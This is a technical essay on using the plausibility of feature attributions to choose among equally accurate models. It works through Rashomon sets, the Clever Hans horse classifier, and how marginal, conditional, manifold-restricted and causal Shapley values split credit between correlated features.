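# Plausibility of feature attributions as a criterion for selecting learned models

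## Choosing between equally accurate models by their feature attributions

People who build predictive models usually judge them on test data, meaning examples they held back from training. Often several models do equally well there, and feature attributions give another way to compare them. A feature attribution assigns each input feature (a column in a table, a pixel, a word) a number that measures how much it contributed to a model's prediction. It is not obvious how much reason there is to prefer a model that relies on features subject experts would expect over one that relies on features they find absurd, though the preference seems natural.

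In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs with labels for twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other was an older kind of classifier that uses Fisher vectors, which compress the local textures of a whole image into one long list of numbers. The two were almost equally good at identifying horses, with 81.60% average precision for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the photographs that contain a horse above those that don't. When the researchers traced the predictions back to the pixels, they found that the network's evidence lay on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

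Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The tag appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell markedly, but the network's barely changed. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

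The test score could not have exposed this reliance on the tag, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. Horses carry the tag in both sets, so a correct answer counts the same whether it is based on the tag or the horse. A larger test set from the same source would have the same defect. Distinguishing the two models requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Horse photographs without tags would provide one.

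### The set of good models

To say what counts as a tie, fix a class of models $F$ and a loss $L$ that measures prediction error, and let $f^*$ be the model in $F$ with the lowest loss. The set of good models, or Rashomon set, contains every model whose loss is within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

The notation is close to that of *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023). Some papers, such as *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), use a relative margin instead. Either way, someone has to choose $\epsilon$. The horse classifiers count as equally accurate only if the margin is at least 1.15 points of average precision. For most classes of model, listing every model within the margin is impractical, so the choice is between whichever candidates someone happened to train.

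In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about equal accuracy, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who tell conflicting stories of one crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models will typically have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and "each one tells a different story about which variables are important". He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman saw this mostly as a problem, and suggested averaging over many competing models as one way to avoid choosing between them.

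Choosing blindly between equally accurate models can lead to very wrong predictions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar error on data like the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Yet in the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. Because both fit the early data equally well, epidemiologists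 use outside knowledge of how long patients stay infectious to decide which is right.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish ties between equally accurate models from what they call structural failure. For example, some skin-lesion photographs show surgical ink around lesions that a doctor already suspected. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, some of which may not be recoverable from the lesion itself, so the most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. A model that ignores the ink will score lower on the test set, so a rule for choosing between equally accurate models won't select it. Such a rule helps only when a sound model is already among the good ones and the test score doesn't distinguish it from the others.

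Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a large set of good models is an opportunity. If many models predict equally well, a user can choose one that also meets another requirement without losing accuracy, such as fairness, agreement with domain knowledge, or predictions that never fall as a given feature increases. This is the best general argument for selecting on something besides test error, but it gives weaker support to selecting on attributions. Rudin and colleagues want users to read the model itself, for example a decision tree with seven leaves. They distrust explanations computed afterwards for a model too complex to read, because such an explanation may name factors other than the ones the model used.

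### Local and global attributions

A local attribution describes how a feature affected one prediction, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. In a model of loan default, a positive attribution for "late payments" means that this applicant's late payments raised the predicted risk. SHAP, the most widely used family of attribution methods for tabular data, computes or estimates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed.

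A global attribution concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The usual way to get from one to the other is to average the sizes of the local values and ignore their signs. If $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for example $i$, then over $N$ examples the global value is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_j(x_i)|$$

and sorting the features by $I_j$ gives a ranking. The absolute value is there for a reason. A feature that adds 0.3 to half of the predictions and takes 0.3 from the other half has a plain average of zero, although it affects every prediction. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.3. The price is that the ranking no longer shows the direction of an effect, so an expert who knows only that income should lower the risk cannot check that against $I_j$.

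Averages can also hide a minority of predictions made for bad reasons. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher vector classifier's horse predictions by where the relevance fell and found four strategies: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. The same procedure showed that the neural network, which had looked sensible on horses, relied partly on the padding used to make images square when it classified aeroplanes. People had missed this when they earlier inspected its attributions for all twenty classes.

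### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution can fail by being implausible or by being unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. For attributions, plausibility is the extent to which they match what people who know the domain expect.

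The attribution to the copyright tag is faithful but implausible. The cutting and pasting confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, but a person would not accept the tag as a reason to see a horse. Jacovi and Goldberg find the reverse in systems where a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a text explanation of each decision. The text will sound like something a person would say, but nothing ties it to how the model reached its decision. They imagine a judge who reads such an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending and takes it for the model's actual reasoning, and they think this may be the worst case.

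People cannot judge an attribution's faithfulness by looking at it. If they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so their approval measures only plausibility. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the features that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A model with more plausible attributions does not necessarily have more faithful ones. Networks made robust to noise tend to produce attribution maps that look better to people, but in *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) found that these networks were not generally more explainable on their proposed test of faithfulness.

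Most of this literature uses plausibility to grade explanation methods, and the objections to that use are strong. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object that if every explanation has to match one fixed "correct" answer, methods get rewarded for giving the same explanation whatever the model used. In model selection, the explanation method stays fixed and the models vary. This relies on a point Biecek and Samek (2024) make in *Position*, that a mismatch between an explanation and an expert's marking may come from bad behaviour by the model rather than a bad explanation method, though it need not. If a method always highlighted the outline of the animal, both horse classifiers would get full marks, and plausibility could not separate them.

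### Turning domain knowledge into a score

Comparing candidate models by plausibility requires a written statement of the domain knowledge. A plausibility score then measures how closely a model's attributions agree with that statement. Rawal and colleagues define agreement measures for lists, signs and rankings, and Bach and colleagues provide one for image regions. For text, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often compare the words a model highlights with the words human annotators marked.

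| Form of knowledge | Example | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | Late payments, income and debt matter | Share of the model's top *n* features that are on the list |
| Expected signs | Late payments and debt raise the risk, a good income lowers it | Share of the top *n* features that are on the list and have the right sign |
| Expected ranking | Late payments matter most, then income, then debt | Share of feature pairs in the expected order |
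| Marked image region | A box around the horse | Average relevance per pixel outside the box, divided by the average inside (lower is better) |
| Marked words | The words in a review that express approval | Overlap between the model's highlighted words and the marked ones |

These scores can differ for the same model, so how plausible the model appears depends on which piece of knowledge the expert wrote down. Suppose an applicant has a good income, many late payments and large debts, and a model's attributions for the risk of default are +0.30 for late payments, +0.20 for postcode, +0.10 for income and +0.05 for debt. Two of the model's top three features are on the expert's list, which gives a score of 2/3. Only late payments is both on the list and right in sign, which gives 1/3. The three features that the expert ranked are in the expected order, which gives a perfect score of 1.

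The scores are also coarse. Rawal and colleagues give the example of two linear models, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Measures that use only signs and ranks cannot distinguish the two models, although the balance between the features is different. A marked region can also be too strict. Bach and colleagues thought it sensible for rail tracks to count towards "train", but the tracks lie mostly outside any box around the train, so the ratio in the table would count them against the model.

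### What the criterion assumes

Preferring the more plausible of two equally accurate models makes sense only under three conditions. First, equally accurate models must differ in their attributions. They often do, but how much depends on the setting. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) trained models on 28 datasets with two automatic model-building packages, AutoGluon and H2O. With a small margin $\epsilon$ for counting a model as good, the good AutoGluon models mostly shared at least one top feature, while the good H2O models agreed much less. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports substantial disagreement in 35.4% of comparisons between models that make the same prediction.

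Attributions must also reflect what the model relies on; otherwise the criterion selects for explanations that only look plausible. They may not reflect it even when no one has manipulated them. Rawal and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one prediction by a network that predicts diabetes. Body mass index counted against diabetes under SHAP and in favour of it under two of the other methods. An expert who judged the network by the sign of that attribution would therefore accept or reject it depending on the method used.

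The last assumption is that agreement with domain knowledge correlates with a property people want, above all accuracy under distribution shift. I don't think the horse example establishes this, even though the absurd feature in that case was also fragile.

D'Amour and colleagues provide another example of how much the choice between equally accurate models can matter. They built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, each using different representatives from clusters of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied far more widely on people outside that group, and the British results barely predicted it (a rank correlation of 0.135). Some scores were clearly better than others. Whether an expert could have identified them from their attributions is a separate question, and an expert with wrong expectations would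 choose badly.

The cases that follow test these assumptions, starting with what attributions do when two features are correlated.

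## Shapley values when two features are correlated

When two features carry almost the same information, a model can use either or both and predict about equally well. Correlated features can therefore easily produce ties between models that rely on different inputs. They also complicate attribution, because the two standard versions of the Shapley value divide credit between them very differently. A small example with exact answers shows how much this matters for choosing a model.

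### Three models with nearly the same error

Suppose a clinic measures one substance in a patient's blood with two instruments. The readings $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The clinic wants to predict $Y = X_1 + X_2 + e$, where the noise $e$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both readings. The candidates are the linear models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$.

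The error of $x_1 + x_2$ is the noise alone, so its mean squared error is 1.00. The error of $2x_1$ is

$$Y - 2X_1 = (X_2 - X_1) + e$$

The variance of $X_2 - X_1$ is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.99 = 0.02$, and adding the noise gives 1.02. By symmetry, $2x_2$ also gives 1.02. With a margin of 0.02, all three models belong to the set of good models, and they would be hard to tell apart on a test set. If everything is normally distributed, the measured gap between $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ on 100 test patients has a standard error of about 0.028, which is larger than the true gap of 0.02.

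The models' errors differ under distribution shift, and which model is most accurate depends on the shift. If the readings became uncorrelated while $Y$ still equalled their sum plus noise, the errors of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ would rise to 3, while the error of $x_1 + x_2$ would stay at 1. If instead the second instrument broke and always returned 0, $2x_1$ would keep its error of 1.02, but the error of $x_1 + x_2$ would rise to 2 and that of $2x_2$ to 4.98. Someone who knows that the second instrument is unreliable has a good reason to prefer $2x_1$, and would want to be able to identify that model from its attributions.

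### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's payoff among its members. For a predictive model, the features are the members, and the payoff $v(S)$ is what the model predicts when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

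The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the features already revealed. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Two features allow only two orders, so the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) lists four axioms that only this formula satisfies. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction (efficiency). A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero (dummy). Two features that change $v$ equally when added to any set of the other features get equal values (symmetry). If one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs (additivity).

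Additivity is the least obvious of the four Shapley axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that it suits models that are sums but can mislead for other models. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever its value. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets an attribution of 0.5.

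All four axioms concern the value function $v$, not the model $f$. The model accepts only complete inputs, so someone has to decide what counts as its prediction when a feature is missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley methods.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the features outside $S$. The marginal value function lets the unknown features vary as they do in the whole population, whatever the known ones are:

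$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional value function lets them vary only as they do among cases that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

To estimate the marginal $v(\{1\})$ for one patient, we keep that patient's first reading, substitute the second reading from each of the other patients in turn, and average the predictions. For the conditional version, we average only over patients whose first reading matches. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

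The conditional version needs the expected value of one reading given the other. If the readings are jointly normal with these means and variances, then $E[X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1] = 0.99x_1$, and likewise with the readings swapped. A correlation of 0.99 does not by itself guarantee that the conditional expectation is linear, and *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) states linearity as an assumption in its two-feature example. Under that assumption, the value functions for the model $2x_1$ are as follows.

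| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ only | $2x_1$ | $2x_1$ |
| $X_2$ only | 0 | $2 \times 0.99x_2 = 1.98x_2$ |
| Both | $2x_1$ | $2x_1$ |

They differ in one row. When only the second reading is known, the marginal calculation treats the first as anybody's, so the average prediction is 0. The conditional calculation uses the second reading to guess the first. Putting the marginal column into the formula gives

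$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2x_1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2x_1 - 0) = 2x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2x_1 - 2x_1) = 0$$

and the conditional column gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2x_1 - 1.98x_2) = 2x_1 - 0.99x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.98x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2x_1 - 2x_1) = 0.99x_2$$

For $2x_2$, swap the two features. For $x_1 + x_2$, the marginal values are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its conditional value function is $1.99x_1$ when only the first reading is known and $1.99x_2$ when only the second is, so $\phi_1 = 1.495x_1 - 0.495x_2$, and $\phi_2$ is the same with the readings swapped. Rozenfeld's general formula for a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with correlation $\rho$ confirms these results:

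$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

For a patient whose readings are both 1, every model predicts 2, and the attributions are:

| Model | Mean squared error | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 1.02 | (2, 0) | (1.01, 0.99) |
| $2x_2$ | 1.02 | (0, 2) | (0.99, 1.01) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1.00 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

### What this does to a plausibility score

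The marginal values differ sharply across the three models, while the conditional values are nearly the same. For $2x_1$, the conditional values also assign almost half of the credit (0.99 out of 2) to a reading that the model never uses.

Suppose an expert writes down that the first instrument should matter and the second should not, and the plausibility score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the first. With marginal values, the models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ score 1, 0 and 0.5. With conditional values, they score 0.505, 0.495 and 0.5. A score based only on which feature ranks first would still favour $2x_1$, but the two features' raw attributions would differ by only 0.02. Conditional values have to be estimated in practice, and an error of a few hundredths could reverse the ranking.

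Averaging over many patients does not help much. For normally distributed readings, the model $2x_1$ has mean absolute attributions of 1.60 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ with marginal Shapley values, and 0.82 and 0.79 with conditional ones. If the expert had written that both readings should count, marginal values would be evidence against $2x_1$, but all three models would pass on conditional values.

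The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, its marginal Shapley values were zero, but its conditional values were not, because it correlates with the features the model did use.

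Conditional Shapley values generally separate good models poorly because good models make similar predictions. Suppose the loss is squared error and the best model in the class is the true conditional mean of the target. A model's excess loss is then the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the best model, so two models within $\epsilon$ of the best loss have predictions that differ by at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in root mean square. By additivity, the difference between their conditional Shapley values is the conditional Shapley value of the difference between their predictions. Revealing one more feature changes a function's conditional expectation, in root mean square, by at most the root mean square of the function itself. A feature's conditional values in the two models therefore also differ by at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in root mean square. In the example, this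 bound is 0.28, while the marginal values of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ differ by 2.

The bound assumes that the candidates are close to the best possible predictor. Two mediocre models can have the same overall error but make their mistakes on different patients, and their conditional values can then differ a good deal. The closer both models are to the best possible predictor, the less their conditional values can differ, and the less those values can help in choosing between them.

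Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that, in the extreme case, two models that give the same outputs wherever data occur have identical conditional values, which they count as an advantage. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on dependence on sex. The second network agreed with the first on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal value for sex was zero, but its conditional values resembled those of the first network. Frye and colleagues conclude that the marginal values hid a dependence, since the second network's decisions carried much the same information about sex. Someone selecting models by marginal values would have seen plausibility improve even though hardly any predictions changed.

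### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think that conditional Shapley values are the wrong measure of feature relevance because they can credit a feature that the model ignores. Their simplest example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with two binary features that are always equal and take the value 1 with probability 1/2. When both are 1, the prediction exceeds its average by 1/2, and the conditional values give 1/4 to each feature, even though changing $x_2$ alone would not change the model's output.

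Their argument rests on the distinction between observing a value and setting it, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl marks with the notation $do(X = x)$. Observing a high first reading is evidence that the second is high too. Typing a high number into the first input of a program has no effect on the number in the second input. An attribution is meant to describe the program, so Janzing and colleagues separate the feature in the world from the number the program receives and ask what happens when someone sets the number. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, and therefore

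$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. This requires only the causal knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output. The original SHAP proposal justified the method with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues hold that the marginal expectations are the right definition.

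Rozenfeld goes further and concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it with correlated features. With two features, the conditional values are the average of the values for a world in which $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and those for a world in which $X_2$ causes $X_1$. For $2x_1$ at the point (1, 1), these are (2, 0) and (0.02, 1.98), which average to (1.01, 0.99). The two causal directions cannot both be the full explanation, and if the instruments only measure the same blood, neither feature causes the other.

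Chen and colleagues compared the two versions using a logistic regression trained to predict default on data from LendingClub, a lending platform. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the population average, one at a time in that order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was almost inevitable, because the test changes a feature without changing the features correlated with it, just as the marginal calculation does. It still shows that marginal values are the better choice for finding which inputs move the model's output.

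### The case for conditional values

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treats Shapley values based on conditional expectations as the true ones, because the conditional expectation is the best guess at the prediction, in squared error, when only some features are known. The paper measures the error of Kernel SHAP, a standard method that fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. In a linear model with three normal features, Kernel SHAP did worse than every alternative the paper proposed once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder simulation with ten skewed features, its mean absolute error was 1.182, against 0.199 for the best proposed method.

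They also trained a boosted tree model on data from mortgage customers. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk of default the most under their method and lowered it the most under Kernel SHAP. An expert who knew whether that group should raise or lower the risk would have accepted the model under one method and rejected it under the other. The simulations can't show which verdict is right, because they assume the conditional definition that Janzing and colleagues reject. The simulations do show that marginal values are a poor estimate of conditional ones, even at modest correlations.

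Frye and colleagues offer evidence that does not assume the definition is right. They generated data with 20 features that track one hidden on-off variable, except that in 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features track its opposite. An outlier detector reached 100% accuracy. The correct explanation of any outlier is that its first five features disagree with the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those five did not get the five largest values. Marginal explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases when the features had minimal noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values had a far lower error rate. Marginal values failed because their calculation combines parts of different cases, and combining parts of two normal cases often creates an outlier whose features disagree.

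Chen and colleagues resolve the dispute by making the choice depend on the purpose of the explanation. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit the rejected loan applicant, who is subject to that particular model's decision. A biologist using a model to find genes that affect a drug response is better served by conditional values, which are "true to the data", because it doesn't matter to her which of two correlated genes the model uses. To test the second case, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. With a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

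Changing the model can also provide this benefit. An elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the Lasso's penalty on absolute ones, spreads weight over correlated features, and its marginal Shapley values recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso's did. In the clinic example, the penalty on absolute coefficients is 2 for both $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, so it does not favour either. The penalty on squared coefficients is 4 for $2x_1$ and 2 for $x_1 + x_2$, so it favours $x_1 + x_2$. Training choices like these, or the way boosted trees split credit between correlated features, can determine which of several equally accurate models a person sees.

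The distinction by purpose is useful for model selection if the expert's statement is equally clear. An expert who says "Late payments are informative about default" is making a claim about the world, and the conditional values of every good model will tend to agree with it. To break a tie, a selector therefore needs claims about the model itself, such as "The model should rely on late payments and not on postcode", and marginal values are the natural way to check them.

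### Inputs that never occur

Marginal values also have a serious problem, because pasting one patient's first reading next to another patient's second reading produces pairs that real patients don't have. Among patients whose first reading is 1, the second averages 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so about 95% of them lie between 0.71 and 1.27. A second reading drawn from the whole population falls outside that range about 86% of the time. Rozenfeld gives the example of a dataset that records age and possession of a driving licence, where pasting can produce a child who is licensed to drive. Kumar and colleagues add the case of an engineered feature, such as the product of two others, where changing one of the three on its own means that the engineered feature no longer equals the product.

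For the linear models in the example this does no harm, because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere. A neural network or a tree ensemble can behave in any way where it had no training data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.85 and a target equal to the first. One model returns the first feature everywhere. Another does the same inside the region that holds 99.9% of the data, but adds five times the second feature outside it. Both have a test error of zero. For the second model, ordinary interventional Shapley values ranked the second feature highest for more than half of 500 test points, even though the model does not use that feature inside the region.

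Some of that sensitivity is useful for selecting models. The models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ differ only where the two readings disagree, so no method can separate them without testing such inputs. But marginal values weight these inputs by how often random pasting produces them, which may have little to do with any shift the model will encounter. For example, a broken instrument that returns 0 produces one particular departure from the data, and pasting mixes it with many others.

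Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they can change when a redundant feature is added, as Kumar and colleagues illustrate with a duplicated feature. Suppose the clinic's dataset has a third column that is an exact copy of $X_2$. The model is still $2x_1$, but at the point (1, 1, 1) the conditional values become 0.68 for $X_1$ and 0.66 for each of the two copies. The only feature the model uses has lost a third of its credit to a redundant column, so a plausibility score would change even though the model has not. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

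### Manifold-restricted and causal values

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie. Their value function sets the known features as in the marginal version, but averages only over inputs that fall inside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\big]$$

In the simulation, this version ranked the unused feature first for 4% of the test points when the model was simple and for about 10% when it behaved oddly outside the data. Conditional values ranked that feature first for over 30% of points even with the simple model. Enlarging the region brings the result closer to marginal values but gives less protection against odd behaviour outside the data.

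A correlation of 0.99 leaves little room for the compromise. Let $Z$ be the band where the two readings differ by at most 0.3, which contains about 97% of real patients if the readings are normal. For $2x_1$ at (1, 1), setting only the second reading to 1 leaves first readings between 0.7 and 1.3. Their average is 0.97, so $v(\{2\}) = 1.94$ and the attributions are (1.03, 0.97), almost the same as the conditional ones. Even a band that allows differences of up to 1, which is seven standard deviations of the difference, gives (1.28, 0.72). Any explanation that keeps close to the data gives similar attributions to features that are nearly interchangeable in the data.

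Heskes and colleagues respond to the dispute by using causal knowledge. Their causal Shapley values use $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, as Janzing and colleagues do, but they intervene on the real feature rather than the model's input, so setting a feature also changes whatever it causes. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. It makes the same prediction for two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, and the marginal values are the same for both days. Causal values also give the season some credit, because the season affects the temperature and 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter.

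For $2x_1$, the answer now depends on how the two readings are related:

| Value function for $2x_1$ at (1, 1) | Credit to $X_1$ | Credit to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Manifold-restricted, band of 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Causal, $X_1$ causes $X_2$ or both share a cause | 2 | 0 |
| Causal, $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric causal, $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0.02 | 1.98 |

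The asymmetric version in the last row counts only the order in which the cause comes before the effect, so almost all the credit goes to a feature the model does not read. That is a defensible description of where the prediction ultimately comes from, but a bad way to find out which instrument the model depends on. Causal values also require the user to supply at least a partial causal order. An expert who can write down which features should matter may well be able to do this, but a mistake in the order would change the score of every candidate.

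### Other attribution methods

Methods outside the Shapley family involve the same choice, usually implicitly. LIME fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour around one case. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes the simple model's coefficients as attribution scores. If LIME varies the two readings independently around (1, 1), it recovers coefficients of 2 and 0 for $2x_1$, in line with the marginal values. If it draws realistic nearby cases instead, the readings move together, and any penalty on squared coefficients pulls the fit towards an even split.

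Permutation importance shuffles one column of the test data and records how much the error grows. Shuffling the first reading raises the error of $2x_1$ from 1.02 to 8.98, and shuffling the second has no effect. For $x_1 + x_2$, shuffling either one raises the error from 1 to 3. The method therefore separates the two models, as marginal values do. It also breaks correlations in the same way, so Kumar and colleagues extend their warning about unfamiliar inputs to it. If we instead delete either reading and retrain, the best new model has an error of about 1.02, so each reading looks dispensable.

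Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. For $2x_1$ the gradient is (2, 0) everywhere. Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance:

$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

From a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 1), this also gives (2, 0). The method still depends on the model's behavior at unrealistic inputs, even though every point on that line is a realistic pair of readings. Each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one reading while the other stays fixed, and that change leads away from the data, where training has done little to constrain the model's slope. Taufiq and colleagues cite work in which researchers changed a neural network's gradient-based explanations without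 hurting its accuracy.

### What a selector can do

The first precaution is to choose the value function before computing any attributions. Someone who tries both marginal and conditional values and keeps the result they prefer can make $2x_1$ look like a model that depends on one instrument or one that balances two. The choice should follow from the expert's statement, and if that statement is about what the model ought to rely on, marginal values are normally the right choice. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, arguing that every attribution method makes assumptions.

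A selector can easily break this rule by accident. Chen, Covert and colleagues list 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values, not all of which estimate the same quantity. Kernel SHAP targets marginal values. Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for tree ensembles, has one variant that targets marginal values and another that roughly approximates conditional ones. If a selector explains a tree ensemble with the second variant and a neural network with Kernel SHAP, a difference in plausibility may come from the software. The background data, which supplies the replacement values for the calculation, should also be the same for every candidate.

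When the likely shift is known, testing for it directly is even better. Setting the second reading to 0 in the test data and recomputing the error shows which of the three models remains accurate when that instrument breaks. This test doesn't require a value function.

The other option is to score correlated features as a group. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, put whole groups of features in the place of single ones in the Shapley formula. With $G$ groups $\mathcal{G}_1, \dots, \mathcal{G}_G$, the value of group $i$ is

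$$\phi_{\mathcal{G}_i} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\big[v(T \cup \mathcal{G}_i) - v(T)\big]$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of the other groups and $|T|$ counts groups. If the two readings form the only group, its value is the prediction minus the average prediction. At (1, 1) that is 2 for all three models, whether the value function is marginal or conditional. Grouping also cuts the cost. With 50 features in five groups, the number of terms falls by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

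A group's Shapley value is often calculated by adding up its members' separate values. Jullum and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as treating the group as a single feature if the groups are independent of each other and the model is a sum of one function per group. Otherwise the sum can be wrong. In the dataset with the copied column, the separate conditional values of $X_2$ and its copy add up to 1.32. Treating them as one group gives the group 0.99 and $X_1$ 1.01, the same values as before the copy was added.

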